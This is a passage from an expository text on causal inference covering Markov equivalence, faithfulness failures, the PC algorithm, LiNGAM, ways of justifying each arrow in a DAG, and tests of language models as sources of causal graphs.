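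Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables. Ten variables have about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes, with an average of only 3.7 graphs each, and more than a quarter of the classes contain a single graph. The small average is encouraging, but class sizes vary widely. The ten-variable graphs with an arrow between every pair of variables form one class of 3,628,800. Even a small class can contain graphs that imply different conclusions about the effect somebody needs to know, as the three graphs of sleep, stress and headaches do.

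A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and the assumptions together determine it uniquely. In the survey, assuming faithfulness and no hidden common causes, the adjacencies X – Z and Z – Y are identifiable. The effect of X on Y is not identifiable, because it could be 0.4 or 0. An analyst could therefore justify publishing the graph X – Z – Y without arrowheads, but would need some other source of knowledge to add them.

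### Hidden common causes

The candidate graphs so far include only the three measured variables. Suppose a heavy workload, which the survey did not record, causes both stress and, through eye strain, headaches, while stress disrupts sleep. The graph is X ← Z ← workload → Y. Sleep and headaches are still independent given stress, so this graph also fits the survey, but in it stress has no effect on headaches. A graph in which an unmeasured variable affects both sleep and stress, and stress causes headaches, fits as well.

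The candidates multiply further when two variables are joined by both an arrow and a hidden common cause. Let H be a hidden variable with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.96 with poor sleep, and let

Z = −0.4X + 1.25H + noise, Y = 0.5Z + noise

The correlation between X and Z is −0.4 + 1.25 × 0.96 = 0.8, and the other correlations also match the survey. Yet raising X by one unit now lowers Y by 0.2. Other choices of H can produce an effect of any size. Such a close association between H and X may be implausible in a particular application, but only someone who knows about sleep and stress can judge that.

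With the right extra variables, observational data can establish an arrow even when there may be hidden causes. Suppose the survey also recorded noisy neighbours and pressure at work, which are independent of each other. Suppose also that each is associated with stress and with headaches, but not with headaches among people with the same stress score. If headaches caused stress, noisy neighbours would have no association with headaches overall. If a hidden variable caused both stress and headaches, stress would be a collider between noisy neighbours and that variable, and comparing people with equal stress would create an association between noisy neighbours and headaches. Stress must therefore cause headaches, assuming faithfulness, which means that no independence is accidental. Verma and Pearl call an arrow that appears in every candidate graph a genuine cause.

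### When influences cancel

Return to the chain, and suppose that bad sleepers also take naps, which relieve headaches directly. Keep Z = 0.8X + noise, and let

Y = 0.5Z − 0.4X + noise

If poor sleep raises headaches by 0.4 through stress and lowers them by 0.4 through naps, the two effects cancel, and the correlation between poor sleep and headaches is exactly zero. The graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence. The distribution therefore violates faithfulness, which requires every independence in the distribution to follow from the graph.

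An analyst who assumes faithfulness would confidently draw the wrong conclusion here. Sleep and headaches are uncorrelated overall but have a correlation of about −0.24 among people with the same stress, which is the pattern a collider produces. The graph X → Z ← Y fits the distribution perfectly, but it implies that headaches cause stress and that relieving stress would not reduce headaches. In the true model, a one-unit reduction in stress lowers headaches by 0.5. Even an experiment on sleep would not reveal the mistake, because changing sleep has no total effect on headaches under either graph.

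Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, describe a case where an experiment would reveal an effect that observational records hide. Smoking raises a measure of disease by 0.72, while a hidden common cause raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers the disease measure by 0.8. The two influences cancel because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so smoking and disease are uncorrelated in the records. An analyst relying on faithfulness would wrongly conclude that smoking does not cause the disease, even though the harm is large.

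The standard defence of assuming no exact cancellation is that it would be a coincidence. If the coefficients come from any smooth distribution, the probability that they cancel exactly is zero. Robins and colleagues add that statisticians make the same assumption whenever they drop a variable from a causal study because its regression coefficient is small. So do people who prune a model's inputs and then leave the pruned variables out of the graph.

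Some cancellations, though, are deliberate. For example, a hospital may give high-risk patients just enough extra care to bring their death rate down to everyone else's. Such policies are common in human institutions, and machine learning datasets often come from these institutions.

### Near-cancellation and finite samples

Correlations can only be estimated from data, so a near-cancellation can mislead as badly as an exact one. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often near-cancellations occur. They generated 10,000 random DAGs for each setting, with linear equations, Gaussian noise and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They then looked for any correlation, with or without other variables held fixed, that the graph allows to be nonzero but is below a threshold λ in absolute value.

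For graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, they found at least one such correlation in nearly all cases at λ = 0.1, in about 90% at λ = 0.01, and in about 70% at λ = 0.001. The proportion rises with more variables or more arrows. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes roughly 80,000 observations, and detecting one of 0.001 takes roughly 8 million.

Those percentages probably overstate the practical danger somewhat. A graph counts as a failure if just one of its many correlations is small, even though missing a tiny direct effect may not matter much. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) separates violations due to cancelling paths from trivial ones, where a coefficient is zero. Uhler and colleagues checked how much small coefficients matter by repeating the simulation with all coefficients at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75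 in size. This reduced failures in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, where many paths join the same two variables and can cancel in more ways. Checking only the correlations that a common discovery algorithm needs reduced failures only slightly. The simulation uses uniform coefficients for convenience, and their real distribution is unknown.

Robins and colleagues prove a more general result about what an analyst can guarantee from a sample. A procedure is pointwise consistent if, for each fixed distribution, its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size can keep that probability small for every distribution under consideration. Only uniform consistency lets an analyst say in advance that a given sample is large enough.

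In the napping example, if the direct effect of sleep on headaches is −0.39 instead of −0.4, the distribution is faithful and the correlation between X and Y is 0.01. An analyst with a sample of 1,000 people will rarely be able to distinguish this from zero, and so will usually infer the collider. With a sample of a million, the analyst would avoid the error, but not if the direct effect were −0.3999. The sample size needed to avoid the error is finite for each faithful distribution, but it has no upper bound that holds for all of them.

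Robins and colleagues prove that, if hidden common causes are possible, the Markov and faithfulness conditions allow pointwise consistent tests of causal effects in their main examples, but not uniformly consistent ones. When the time order is unknown, uniformly consistent tests do not exist even without hidden common causes. Measuring more variables does not restore uniform consistency as long as hidden common causes remain possible. No confidence interval for the effect can both be valid and eventually exclude the wrong values.

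This is a worst-case result. If a Bayesian's prior is fixed and smooth over the coefficients and gives some weight to the absence of hidden common causes, the troublesome distributions matter less as the sample grows. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) recovers uniform consistency under a different assumption. Uhler and colleagues describe that assumption as less restrictive than requiring every relevant correlation to exceed a threshold, though the answer is "undecidable" in some cases. The negative result doesn't rule out useful searches, but an analyst who infers a graph from independence tests can't attach an ordinary error rate to it without assuming more than faithfulness.

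### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that these difficulties remain even when a method uses the whole observed distribution, not just independence tests. The paper divides questions into three layers, from lowest to highest: what people observe, what would happen under interventions, and what would have happened to the same individuals under different circumstances. Its causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layer above unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception.

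Whatever model generated the data, another model generates the same data but implies different effects of interventions. If the observed variables depend on one another, this other model can use a single hidden variable that determines all of them. In the survey, a hidden variable could assign each person a complete set of scores for sleep, stress and headaches. The correlations would be the same, but intervening on any one of the three would not affect the others.

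Bareinboim and colleagues also give an example with yes-or-no variables and no hidden common causes. Z copies X, and Y copies Z, each with occasional errors. If X is a fair coin and each copy is wrong 10% of the time, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If Y is the fair coin instead and the copying runs from Y to Z to X, the joint distribution is identical, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y equals 1 at 0.5.

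Experiments also leave effects on individuals undetermined. Suppose half the patients in each group of a drug trial recover, whether treated or untreated. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering, in which case every patient's outcome depends on it. The trial result is the same either way, so it does not show whether a treated patient who failed to recover would have recovered without the drug.

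The theorem rules out drawing causal conclusions from observational data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that it does not make causal inference from such data impossible in general, and much of their chapter is about inferences that become valid once someone supplies part of the graph. Anyone who draws a graph after fitting a model therefore needs some assumption from outside the data, and ought to be able to name it.

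### What can break the tie

**Interventions.** An experiment that changes stress would distinguish all three original graphs. In the chain, only headaches respond. In the fork, both headaches and sleep respond, and in the reversed chain, only sleep does. An experiment that changes sleep would distinguish the chain from the other two graphs, but not the fork from the reversed chain. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) turns this reasoning into a graphical rule. It adds intervention nodes, much as Dawid does, and compares the enlarged graphs by their adjacencies and unshielded colliders. Researchers can therefore work out which graphs an experiment could eliminate before they run it.

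Randomisation also avoids the negative result about finite samples. It removes the arrows into the treatment, so the causal effect equals a difference between observed groups. Robins and colleagues note that uniformly consistent tests exist for that difference.

**Time order.** If poor sleep came before stress and stress came before headaches, the fork and the reversed chain are both impossible. Uhler and colleagues point out that if there are no hidden common causes, a known order also removes the problem of near-cancellation, because each possible arrow then needs only a standard test of whether its coefficient is zero. Knowing the order helps less when there are hidden common causes. An analysis by Robins and colleagues of three variables like these implies that, under faithfulness, stress must cause headaches. But sleep and stress may share a hidden cause, so the effect of sleep on headaches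 is still unknown. The order must also be the order in which the events happened, which may differ from the order in which they were recorded. For example, a dataset may list a diagnosis before a symptom that the patient had for years.

**Several environments.** Data from places that differ in a known way can roughly substitute for an experiment. Suppose something unrelated to stress or headaches, such as irregular street noise at night, raises the variance of poor sleep from 1 to 4 in a second town. If poor sleep causes stress, regressing stress on poor sleep gives a slope of 0.8 in both towns. If stress causes poor sleep, the slope falls to 0.2 in the second town, because most of the variation in sleep there is unrelated to stress. The comparison works only if the difference between the towns directly affects only sleep. That is also a causal assumption, and it may be no easier to defend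 than the direction of the arrow.

An analyst with a single table of data and no time order can still narrow down the possible graphs by restricting the form of the equations that relate the variables. The best-known restriction is the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM, which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. It assumes linear equations without loops and independent noise terms that are not Gaussian.

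In an example with two dice, linear prediction leaves an error independent of the predictor only when the cause is used to predict the effect. Let X be the number on one die and Z the total of both, so that X causes Z. Z minus X is the number on the other die, which is independent of X. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of X from Z is half the total, and its error is uncorrelated with the total but not independent of it. When the total is 12, the error must be zero because both dice show 6, but when the total is 7, the error can be as large as 2.5.

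The general argument uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which implies that two linear combinations of independent variables cannot be independent if they share a non-Gaussian component (*AdaPS-LiNGAM*, 2026). When the regression runs in the wrong causal direction, the predictor and the error both contain the noise terms of both variables, so they must be dependent. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) applies this to the chain and the fork and concludes that they no longer produce the same distribution when all the noise is non-Gaussian. It also explains that correlations are not enough to find the difference, because a least-squares error is uncorrelated with its predictor in either direction.

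The method fails for the survey. For Gaussian variables, zero correlation implies independence, so the error is independent of the predictor whichever variable is used as the predictor. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) shows that a linear relation between two variables is reversible in this sense only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

That result helps in practice only if the noise differs from Gaussian by enough to notice. Few real variables are exactly Gaussian, but *GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) warns that in many real situations analysts cannot detect the difference effectively. *A direct method for estimating a causal ordering* (2014) guarantees the right answer for its version of LiNGAM only if the data strictly follow the model. As *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) makes clear, the model also assumes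 there are no hidden common causes, which are the rival explanation that most often worries people.

The linearity assumption also needs justification. The yes-or-no variables that copy one another with errors are far from Gaussian, yet both directions fit equally well because their equations are not linear in the required sense. If the equations can take any form, one can always write either X or Z as a function of the other and independent noise.

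An analyst can test some of these assumptions by regressing each variable on the other. If the errors depend on the predictor in both directions, the linear model without hidden causes is wrong. If the errors are independent of the predictor in only one direction, that is evidence for that direction, provided the scores measure what they are meant to. A stress questionnaire that stops at 10 gives everyone with severe stress the same score, which makes the scores non-Gaussian and their relation to sleep curved. LiNGAM may then report a direction that reflects the questionnaire more than whether sleep causes stress.

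## Finding reasons for each arrow and each missing arrow

Observed data usually fit several graphs, so an analyst needs reasons from outside the data to choose among them. The analyst needs a reason for each pair of variables, whether or not an arrow connects them, and twelve variables form 66 pairs.

### A record for every pair

A workable procedure for a graph of the data-generating process has five steps.

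1. List the variables. Include everything that may influence the outcome, even if the dataset doesn't contain it.
2. Put them in order of time, going by when each variable took its value and not by when somebody recorded it. Split a variable that changes into dated versions, such as stress in January and stress in June.
3. Draw every forward arrow, then go through the pairs. For each one, write down the reason for keeping the arrow and its direction, or for deleting it. Consider too whether the two variables share a cause that is missing from the list.
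4. Mark a pair as undecided if the reasons are too weak either way.
5. Draw a separate candidate graph for each way of settling the undecided pairs that could change the answer to the question at hand.

Part of the record for the pneumonia patients might look like this. The first two reasons come from the hospital's doctors, and the others are illustrative.

| Pair | Entry | Reason | What would change the entry |
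|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and intensive care | Arrow from asthma | Staff sent asthmatics straight to intensive care | Admission records that show no such practice |
| Asthma and delay in seeking help (unmeasured) | Undecided | Asthmatics may notice breathing trouble sooner | Interviews about when symptoms began |
| Severity on arrival and intensive care | Arrow from severity | Staff examine patients before choosing a ward | A rule that fixes the ward in advance |
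| Age and intensive care | Arrow from age, kept provisionally | Age comes first, and nothing shows that staff ignored it | A written policy that excludes age |
| Delay and intensive care | No direct arrow | Staff judge patients by their condition on arrival | Evidence that staff also ask how long a patient has been ill |

The number of candidate graphs grows quickly with the number of undecided pairs. If time order leaves two options for each of four pairs, there are 16 candidate graphs. Many of them will lead to the same conclusion about the effect of interest, and the analyst can ignore the differences among those.

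Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, tested several ways of building a graph by estimating an effect that is almost certainly close to zero, the effect on mortality of taking a placebo as instructed. They used data from the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived a heart attack. When they adjusted only for factors measured at the start of the trial, every graph gave a similar, biased estimate. When they also adjusted for factors that changed during the trial, the best graph was one built around the factors that predict death. They recommend starting any hand-drawn graph by listing all the factors that predict the outcome.

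Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, recommend assuming an arrow between any two variables unless theory or evidence justifies leaving it out. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the missing arrows.

### Experiments, time order and mechanism

A randomised experiment is the best available reason for an arrow, but only for an arrow out of the randomised variable. It establishes a total effect, so it can't show whether that effect is direct. A null result is a weaker reason for leaving an arrow out than it seems, because it is compatible with a range of effects around zero and because two real influences may have cancelled each other out.

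Even within a trial, most variables are not randomised. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, recount that mortality in the Coronary Drug Project's placebo group differed by 13.1 percentage points between more and less adherent patients. The original researchers adjusted for other variables but reduced the gap only to 9.4 points. Decades later, better choices of variables and methods reduced it to 2.5. Someone who saw only the unadjusted gap could have confidently drawn an arrow from placebo adherence to survival.

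Time order can rule out an arrow but can't establish one. A teenager's drug use can't have caused the parents' drinking ten years earlier. The parents' drinking came first, but it may not have affected the teenager's drug use. The family's circumstances could have caused both.

An established mechanism can support both an arrow and its direction. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Measured glucose follows

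glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. A large breakfast lowers the predicted chance of diabetes at a given glucose level, because the food already explains the high reading. Nobody concludes that breakfast prevents diabetes, since physiology says that food and diabetes both raise glucose. The graph is therefore a collider, carbohydrates → glucose ← diabetes.

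The reason for omitting an arrow between breakfast and diabetes depends on how Martin and Haufe define the variables. One breakfast doesn't cause diabetes, but years of similar breakfasts might contribute to it, and people who know they have diabetes may eat differently. If an analyst replaced "carbohydrates this morning" with "usual diet", the physiological reason for omitting the arrow would no longer apply. A known mechanism is generally stronger evidence for an arrow than against one, because knowing one route between two variables doesn't rule out others.

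### Published studies

The best-known procedure for extracting arrows from published research is ESC-DAGs, described by Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019) in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*. It begins with a literature search and then takes each study through three stages.

**Mapping** turns the study's conclusions into a graph. The reviewer draws an arrow from the exposure to the outcome, enters every control variable as a cause of both, and joins all the control variables to one another.

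In **translation**, the reviewer tests each arrow and its reverse by asking whether the supposed cause came first, whether the effect is plausible, and whether a theory supports it. The reviewer then imagines everyone in the study having one value of the cause, then another, and asks whether the average outcome would differ. The reviewer deletes an arrow if it fails on timing or plausibility, but not just because no theory supports it.

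During **integration**, researchers combine the surviving arrows from all the studies, check any new pairs of variables that arise, and merge variables that are effectively the same. They record their reasoning in a decision log throughout.

In their example, a hypothetical study estimates the effect of parents' past drinking on teenagers' drinking and controls for the teenager's sex and other drug use. The mapping step draws both controls as common causes of the parents' and the teenager's drinking. Because the parents' drinking came first, the translation step removes the arrow from sex to the parents' drinking and reverses the arrow from drug use. Drug use then lies on a route from the parents' drinking to the teenager's, so controlling for it hides part of the effect being estimated.

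The example also shows why a list of past control variables is a poor reason for arrows. The scoping review *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* warns that the original researchers may have chosen their controls without thinking causally, and adds that ESC-DAGs quickly becomes infeasible when the literature is large. In the application described in *Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research*, reviewers took their initial arrows from statistically significant results. Significance depends partly on sample size, so this approach can miss a real influence that only small studies examined. It can also add an arrow for an association due to a hidden common cause, unless someone catches it during translation.

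### Asking experts

In *Building causal models in pain research*, De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they built a graph with experts. They wanted to know whether poor executive functioning, roughly the ability to hold attention and switch between tasks, keeps people in disabling chronic pain. Eight researchers individually listed possible common causes, agreed on a combined list, put it in time order, drew every arrow from an earlier item to a later one, and then argued about which arrows to remove. Seven people with chronic pain produced their own list in a separate workshop, and a third list came from five published studies.

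The final graph has 18 common causes, whereas the five studies had each adjusted for between one and eight. The patients suggested two of them, side effects of medication and trauma later in life. The researchers could not agree whether lifestyle was a cause or a consequence of executive functioning. They drew it as a consequence and planned to repeat the analysis with it as a cause, which in effect keeps two candidate graphs.

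Some of the reasons for leaving factors out are less convincing. The researchers dropped stigma after experts judged it unlikely to be strongly associated with executive functioning, but a missing arrow means there is no effect at all. The patients also had no time to order their factors, so the researchers ordered them and later decided which to keep.

Experts often disagree about which arrows belong in a graph. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of Alzheimer's disease for which five specialists each drew their own version. The versions differed substantially, and the consensus graph kept any arrow that at least two of the five had drawn, so it could include an arrow that three had left out. Debertin and colleagues also revised earlier experts' work on the Coronary Drug Project, removing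 19 follow-up measurements, including blood pressure and cholesterol, that the original researchers had adjusted for in 1980.

Two experts who agree about the biology can still draw different arrows, because whether pollution causes breathlessness directly or only through lung disease depends on which other variables are in the graph. Asking which variable comes earlier in the causal order avoids this problem. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) notes that establishing this order often takes fewer questions, though only questions about single arrows reveal the graph's detailed structure. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a simulated expert who cannot distinguish direct from indirect causes lets extra arrows into the graph, but these are mostly consistent with the true causal order.

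*Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) calls asking experts about every pair of variables infeasible even for moderately sized graphs, and instead selects the questions whose answers would be most informative. An analyst without such software can similarly focus the experts' time on the pairs where their answers would change the conclusion.

### What applied papers write down

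Few published graphs come with reasons for their arrows. Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using DAGs. Only 144 made a graph available. The median graph had 12 variables and fewer than half of the possible arrows, and 37% of the graphs included an unmeasured variable. Eight of the 144 articles (6%) cited support for at least one arrow, and none reported checking the graph against the article's data.

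A newer audit found somewhat better justification in more selective journals. In *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, Deng and Du (2026) examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Eleven (15%) came with citations to published evidence for their arrows, another 11 came with only a statement that evidence existed, and 50 came with neither. Expert involvement was reported for only 11. The difference from the earlier 6% may reflect the choice of journals more than progress over time.

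Deng and Du also found that 54% of the analyses did not adjust for the variables implied by their own graph. Nineteen left out some of the common causes in the graph, usually because of missing data, and 23 adjusted for variables that were not needed according to the graph. A well-argued graph would not have helped much here, since the researchers did not follow it.

Neither audit assessed whether the graphs were correct. A poorly documented graph can be correct, but a reader cannot tell. *Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research* reports that 15 of 19 studies of surgical patients completed at least half of the ESC-DAGs steps for translation and for the first part of integration, although none cited the protocol. Researchers may therefore reason about their arrows more than they report.

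### The PC algorithm on four variables

Causal discovery algorithms start from the data. One of the oldest is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and uses independence tests to delete arrows and then orient the ones that remain.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that noisy neighbours (N) and pressure at work (W) both cause stress (S), which causes headaches (H). Suppose also that all variances are 1 and that S has a correlation of 0.6 with N, 0.5 with W and 0.5 with H. It follows that N and H have a correlation of 0.30, W and H have a correlation of 0.25, and N and W are uncorrelated.

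1. PC starts by joining every pair with a line that has no arrowhead, which gives six lines.
2. It tests each pair without holding anything fixed. N and W are independent, so it deletes the line N – W and records that nothing had to be held fixed to separate them.
3. It tests the remaining pairs with one other variable held fixed. N and H become independent given S, and so do W and H. PC deletes both lines and records S as the variable that separated each pair. Tests with two variables held fixed delete nothing more, which leaves N – S, W – S and S – H.
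4. It looks for colliders. N and W both touch S but not each other, and PC separated them without holding S fixed. If S were the middle of a chain or a fork, they would have been associated. PC therefore draws N → S ← W.
5. It orients what it can of the rest. An arrow from H into S would create another collider, N → S ← H, but N and H became independent only with S held fixed, which rules a collider out. The last arrow must be S → H.

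PC has recovered the whole graph. Without N and W, it could not have found the direction of the arrow between stress and headaches. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes.

A single mistaken test can reverse an arrow. In a sample of 100 people, a standard test at the 5% level misses a correlation of 0.25 about 29% of the time. If it misses the correlation between work pressure and headaches, PC deletes the line between them in step 2 and records that nothing had to be held fixed. In step 4 it then finds a collider, W → S ← H, so its graph shows headaches causing stress. The graph also implies that noisy neighbours and headaches are uncorrelated, although PC's own test found a correlation. An analyst could notice this contradiction by reading the list of tests as well as the final graph.

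Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, use PC to get a graph for explaining a model's predictions. Where PC leaves lines without arrowheads, they average the effects estimated under the graphs that remain possible. In the sleep survey, the possible effects of poor sleep on headaches are 0.4, 0 and 0. Their mean, about 0.13, is wrong under all three graphs, so reporting the possible effects separately is safer.

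### Discovery algorithms against known answers

Most tests of discovery algorithms use simulated data, and an unintended feature of the simulations can make the task too easy. Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald showed this in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021). Suppose X has variance 1, Z = X + noise and Y = Z + noise, where each noise term has variance 1. The variances of X, Z and Y are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives their causal order. Variance also tends to increase along the causal order in typical benchmark simulations, because each variable accumulates the noise of its causes.

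Reisach and colleagues built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On standard simulated benchmarks, it did about as well as the leading algorithms that search for a graph by continuous optimisation. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, those algorithms did much worse. In real data, a variable's variance depends on its unit of measurement. For example, recording a delay in minutes instead of hours multiplies its variance by 3,600 without changing what causes the delay. PC does not have this particular problem when it uses correlations, which do not depend on units.

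Rescaling did not entirely fix the benchmarks. In 2023 Reisach and colleagues reported that in common simulations, the share of a variable's variance predictable from the other variables also tends to rise along the causal order, and rescaling does not change this share. Weronika Ormaniec and colleagues then proposed standardising each variable during data generation, before it influences the next one. A high score on an older simulated benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will find the right arrows in a hospital's records.

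Interventions provide a harder test. CausalBench, by Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues, uses more than 200,000 measurements from single cells in which biologists had suppressed individual genes. If an algorithm draws an arrow from one gene to another, suppressing the first should change the activity of the second. In the initial comparison, algorithms given the intervention data did no better than those given only data from undisturbed cells, contrary to what simulations had suggested. The test does not separate direct from indirect effects, so it can miss a common error, which is drawing an arrow between two genes when one affects the other only indirectly. For physical systems, Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann have built a small wind tunnel and a light tunnel in which an experimenter can check each arrow by changing a fan or a lamp.

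In one success for causal discovery, Marloes Maathuis and colleagues in 2010 used observations of 63 ordinary yeast cultures to predict which gene deletions would have the largest effects, then compared the predictions with data from 234 strains that each lacked one gene. Their method, which builds on PC, identified large effects much better than chance or standard regression. This result supports using discovery to decide which experiments to run first, but it gives much weaker support for any single arrow and even weaker support for a missing one.

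### The case against discovery algorithms

The statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys made the classic case against these algorithms in *The Grand Leap* (1996) and *Are There Algorithms That Discover Causal Structure?* (1999). They argued that the causal content of the output comes from the assumptions, chiefly the Markov condition and faithfulness, and that nobody had shown that these held in the applications. They also found the real examples in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* unpersuasive, and noted that guarantees for infinitely large samples have little bearing on the samples people have.

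Defenders of the algorithms reply that every causal reading of observational data needs assumptions, and that researchers who interpret regression coefficients causally usually make stronger ones without stating them. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regression, but Freedman was just as critical of causal claims based on it. He preferred the kind of detective work that established the cause of cholera, which combined natural experiments, local knowledge and many separate lines of evidence.

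The yeast results partly weaken the complaint about missing successes, but the CausalBench results strengthen it again somewhat. For a graph drawn after fitting, the objection about assumptions seems more important. An analyst who justifies an arrow with "PC found it" still has to explain why there are no hidden common causes, which takes the same subject knowledge as drawing the graph by hand.

### Graphs suggested by language models

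A language model can propose an arrow for every pair of variables in minutes, and its training text contains a great deal of causal knowledge. But that text also contains the published graphs that researchers use to test the model. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that a high score may therefore show only that the model was trained on the answers.

Srivastava and colleagues tested for memorization by giving a model such as GPT-4 part of a well-known graph and asking for the rest. Given only a dataset's name, the model listed every variable in the Cancer, Child and Alarm graphs. General medical knowledge could not produce those exact lists. Given the variable names but no arrows, the model reproduced every arrow in Asia, Cancer and Earthquake, three small textbook graphs. It recovered fewer arrows on larger graphs, and none on four graphs published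 after 2021 in the same test.

Srivastava and colleagues then compared methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a method finds more of the true arrows and adds fewer false ones. A language model questioned about one variable after another scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on the newer Alzheimer's graph. Using its answers as a starting point for PC raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. Some of the drop between graphs may be due to a harder subject, on which the experts themselves disagreed. But 0.54 is well above what the model achieved by recall, so it did contribute some knowledge. *DMCD* (2026) also reports no sign that its language model had memorised the graphs used to test it, though the model may still have learned from papers it cannot name.

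Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, studied the kinds of mistakes that models make. They asked 12 openly available models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, whether the first variable in each ordered pair from six published graphs directly causes the second. They used five styles of prompt and made about 2.5 million queries.

| Relation in the published graph | Share that the models called a direct cause |
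|---|---|
| Indirect cause | 40.0% |
| Direct cause in the opposite direction | 36.0% |
| Any other pair without an arrow | 28.2% |

The models stated at least 80% confidence in more than four-fifths of their mistakes about indirect and reversed causes. On Hepar2, a medical graph, fewer than one in ten of the arrows that the larger models proposed were in the published version, and these models missed about four in ten of the published arrows. Such a model's answer is therefore a poor reason to leave an arrow out and not a much better reason to draw one. A familiarity check flagged only one of the six graphs, a version of Asia, so memory does not explain the pattern. The published graphs may contain errors, so some answers counted as mistakes may be correct.

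Huntington-Klein and Murray ran a test closer to what an analyst would do. They asked three models from 2024 which of 172 variables were common causes of adherence and death in the Coronary Drug Project. With one style of question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered yes for 80–86% of the variables that experts selected, but also for 65–74% of those that experts rejected. Reordering the multiple-choice options changed the classification of 37% of the variables for Claude and 66% for GPT-4o.

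The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so the error rates probably don't apply to them. But even a better model's answer would not by itself justify an arrow. If the answer is that asthma led to intensive care because of an admission policy, the reason for the arrow is the policy, and the analyst should find and cite it. Srivastava and colleagues argue that even a model that only repeats known science can save a scientist time on the well-studied part of a graph. Language models seem most useful for suggesting common causes that the analyst has forgotten, since a wrong suggestion there wastes only the time spent checking it.

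### Imbens's objection to graphs

The economist Guido Imbens doubts that drawing a full graph is the best use of an analyst's effort. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2020), he accepts that graphs present assumptions clearly but finds few convincing applications in economics. Economists usually look for a setting, such as a lottery or a sudden change in a rule, where a few assumptions identify one effect. A DAG does not show some of those assumptions, such as that a policy never pushes anyone in the opposite direction to the one intended. Prices and quantities also determine each other, which is hard to represent in a graph that forbids loops.

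Pearl replies that economists need the same knowledge but state it in a form that is harder to check. They usually assume that, given certain variables, treatment is independent of the outcomes a person would have with and without it. Most people can't judge that directly, but they can discuss whether severity affects admission to intensive care. Paul Hünermund and Elias Bareinboim have shown how graphs handle several standard problems in econometrics, including selected samples and results carried over from other populations.

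Pearl seems right about how to state assumptions, and Imbens seems right about how many an analyst can defend. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs, which form 1,035 pairs, and no group of doctors will produce a good reason for each. An analyst who wants only the effect of intensive care on survival can leave every arrow among the earlier variables in place because, as Tennant and colleagues note, adjusting for everything that precedes the treatment is sufficient when a graph contains every forward arrow. The analyst then has to defend the time order and the claim that no unmeasured cause affects both treatment and survival. Interpreting all 46 inputs causally would require defending far more assumptions.

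## Testing a proposed graph against data

An analyst may have a good reason for every missing arrow and still have left out one that belongs in the graph. Data can sometimes expose this mistake, because missing arrows imply independences, and an independence that fails in the data is evidence against the graph.

### From missing arrows to tests

In the earlier graph, noisy neighbours and work pressure both cause stress, which causes headaches. Four variables form six pairs, and three of these have no arrow. By d-separation, each missing arrow gives an independence to test:

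- noisy neighbours and work pressure are independent
- noisy neighbours and headaches are independent given stress
- work pressure and headaches are independent given stress

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) demonstrates two free packages, dagitty for R and pgmpy for Python, that list the independences a graph implies.

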